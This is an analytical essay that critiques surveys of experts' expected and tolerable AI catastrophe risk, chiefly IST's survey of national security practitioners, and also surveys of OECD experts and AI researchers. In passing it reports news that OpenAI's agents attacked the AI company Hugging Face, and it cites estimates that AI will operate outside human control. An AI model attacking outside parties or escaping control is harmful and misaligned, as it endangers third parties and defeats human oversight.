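Asking people both how much risk they expect and how much they would tolerate separates their beliefs from their preferences, which no net-benefit question does. Suppose two officials both put the risk at 10% and want the United States to stop pursuing AI leadership. One would accept a risk of up to 5% and the other only 0.1%. Asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, both would say no. Their answers to the paired questions would show that evidence of a much lower risk, say 2%, should change the first official's mind but not the second's. Respondents also state their limit directly, so analysts don't have to infer a minimum cutoff from a favourable answer, as they must with Ipsos's statement.

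The MIT survey of 272 experts measured how much AI risk they expect, but not how much they would tolerate. MIT Sloan reports that the experts considered 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe without further precautions, far above standard limits for tolerable risk. But the experts may think those limits are too strict, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would accept the risk themselves.

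### A majority of 56 people

Only 56 of IST's 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 25 (45%) put the risk of catastrophe in a higher range than the most they thought society should accept, nine (16%) put it in the same range, and 22 (39%) put it in a lower one. IST's headline finding is that a majority (61%) put the risk at or above their tolerance for continuing to pursue global AI leadership. That majority combines the first two groups, which total 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. Even a random sample of 56 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points around the 61%, so the true share could be below half.

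IST's own summaries go further. The press release attributes the view to "a majority of national security experts" without mentioning the 56. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their own threshold, although only 45% of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their threshold. In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili describes the finding as one about loss of control over AI. Respondents seem to have treated loss of control and catastrophe as quite different. 87% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2050.

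The nine people in the middle group might expect more or less risk than they would tolerate. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" for both questions might expect a 4% risk and tolerate 2%, or the reverse. In the text, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the answers about tolerance as the most risk society should accept, but a chart caption describes them as risks at which pursuing leadership would be unacceptable. If respondents saw the caption's wording, all nine considered the risk too high.

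At least 12 of the 25 people who said the risk was above their limit did not "strongly" prioritise safety when IST asked about the balance between speed and safety in AI development. We can infer this because only 12% of all respondents, or at most 13 people, gave that answer. Overall, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed.

### National leadership as the benefit

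These 12 or more people may have had a good reason. In Jones's model, a planner who refuses AI removes its danger, but a country that gives up the lead does not, because others can keep building. Suppose an official thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the United States pursues leadership and 9% if it leaves the lead to China. She might say that society should accept 10%, counting the total risk, or 1%, counting only what her country adds by going ahead. If she says 1%, she counts in IST's comparison as someone who thinks the risk is too high, even though she wants to go ahead.

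IST also didn't specify how much leadership is worth, so one respondent may have imagined slightly faster growth and another avoiding defeat in a war. More than half of respondents mentioned health when describing what AI could offer humanity, and some of them might accept a higher risk for a cure for cancer than for an advantage over China. Leadership also mainly benefits Americans, while a catastrophe could kill people anywhere. A respondent who took "society" to mean the United States could set a different limit from one who took it to mean the world.

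The limits aren't directly comparable with cutoffs for extinction. Ten million people are about 0.12% of the world's population, so a 20% chance of losing exactly that many gives the average person about one chance in 4,100 of dying. A 1% chance of extinction gives that person one chance in 100. An official who accepts the first risk may be more cautious than an Australian who accepts the second for a longer life. The 35% who set their limit below 1%, however, would presumably refuse a 1% risk of extinction for the same benefit.

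### Who answered, and who paid

These respondents don't represent the American public or even national security professionals in general. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue and are interested in its risks. People who take part because they are worried will tend to give high estimates and low limits, and both would raise the 61%. In the foreword, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan write that the sample size was designed to avoid too much bias in either direction. But recruiting more people through the same networks would only reduce chance error, not make the sample more representative.

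The wording of a survey on AI risk can lead sceptics to decline it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which half of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited, but he declined after reading the questions because he thought their framing promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate how much risk researchers see.

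The survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, also has a view on the subject, having published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), the announcement by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), calls the sponsor a partner and says the project would study policymakers' "risk appetites given tradeoffs", so the comparison was planned from the start. IST addresses general concerns about sponsorship with a policy of intellectual independence, under which the authors alone are responsible for the analysis. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also advised on the questions. Some of the results do not help a campaign for caution, such as the finding that 26% would accept a risk of 5% or more.

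The survey closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili expects this and similar incidents would have influenced the results. If IST repeated the survey with the same people, the paired questions could show whether such news raises their estimates of the risk, lowers the amount of risk they would tolerate, or both.

### Experts on how to set a limit

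Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how to set limits for AI rather than how high the limits should be. They invited 379 specialists, most of them from an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

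| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| If an AI system exceeds a risk threshold, its developer should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

A "risk threshold" here is a probability and severity of harm above which further precautions are necessary. An expert could therefore support a 0.1% threshold for extinction to make a company run more tests, and still accept a 2% risk if those tests found nothing to fix.

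Participants seem to have been more favourable to separate thresholds for different harms, judging by the order in which Schuett and colleagues chart the answers, so the rating of −0.67 doesn't mean that they opposed limits on risk. Separate thresholds would allow a stricter limit for extinction than for a financial loss. Participants were less sure that thresholds should be numerical, with 32% neither agreeing nor disagreeing, the largest neutral share for any statement.

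One set of statements covered nine ways to justify thresholds. The order of the chart suggests that cost-benefit analysis was among the most popular and people's preferences the least popular. But an analyst can't weigh extinction against economic growth without deciding how much each matters, and Jones bases those weights on people's own choices about danger. An expert who wants a cost-benefit analysis without consulting people's preferences would need another basis for those weights.

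Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation on the OECD's AI website. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Thirteen participants discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm. Some doubted that these were practical, and one objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because they asked how to set them but never whether they are suitable.

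### What AI researchers would put first

A survey of 475 AAAI members seems to show that AI researchers are cautious. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77% prioritized designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", while 23% preferred "the direct pursuit of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

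Almost anyone could choose the first option, because it uses the word "acceptable" and each respondent decides what that means. A researcher who would accept a 10% risk of extinction for a cure for ageing could give the same answer as one who would refuse a one-in-a-million risk. The 23% may not be reckless, since some may think that AGI itself would have the best balance of benefits and risks.

Some members may also have doubted that AGI was within reach. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce it, so at least 53% of members must have both held that view and put an acceptable balance first. Those members could have prioritized the balance because they considered pursuing AGI a waste of effort, regardless of its dangers.

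O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers how AI's benefits compare with its risks. Of the 4,260 who answered in summer 2024, 87% thought the benefits outweighed or equaled the risks. If these researchers resemble those in the AI Impacts survey, at least 37% both held this view and saw at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. If they 
had weighed that danger, which is a generous assumption, the highest risk they would tolerate is about 5% or more.

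However, few of them may have had extinction in mind. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain and divided they are, which is a reason to be cautious about their estimates of the risk. There is a different reason to be cautious about how much risk they would accept. Researchers may know more than other people about how AI could fail, but they can't work out from that how much danger everyone else should bear.
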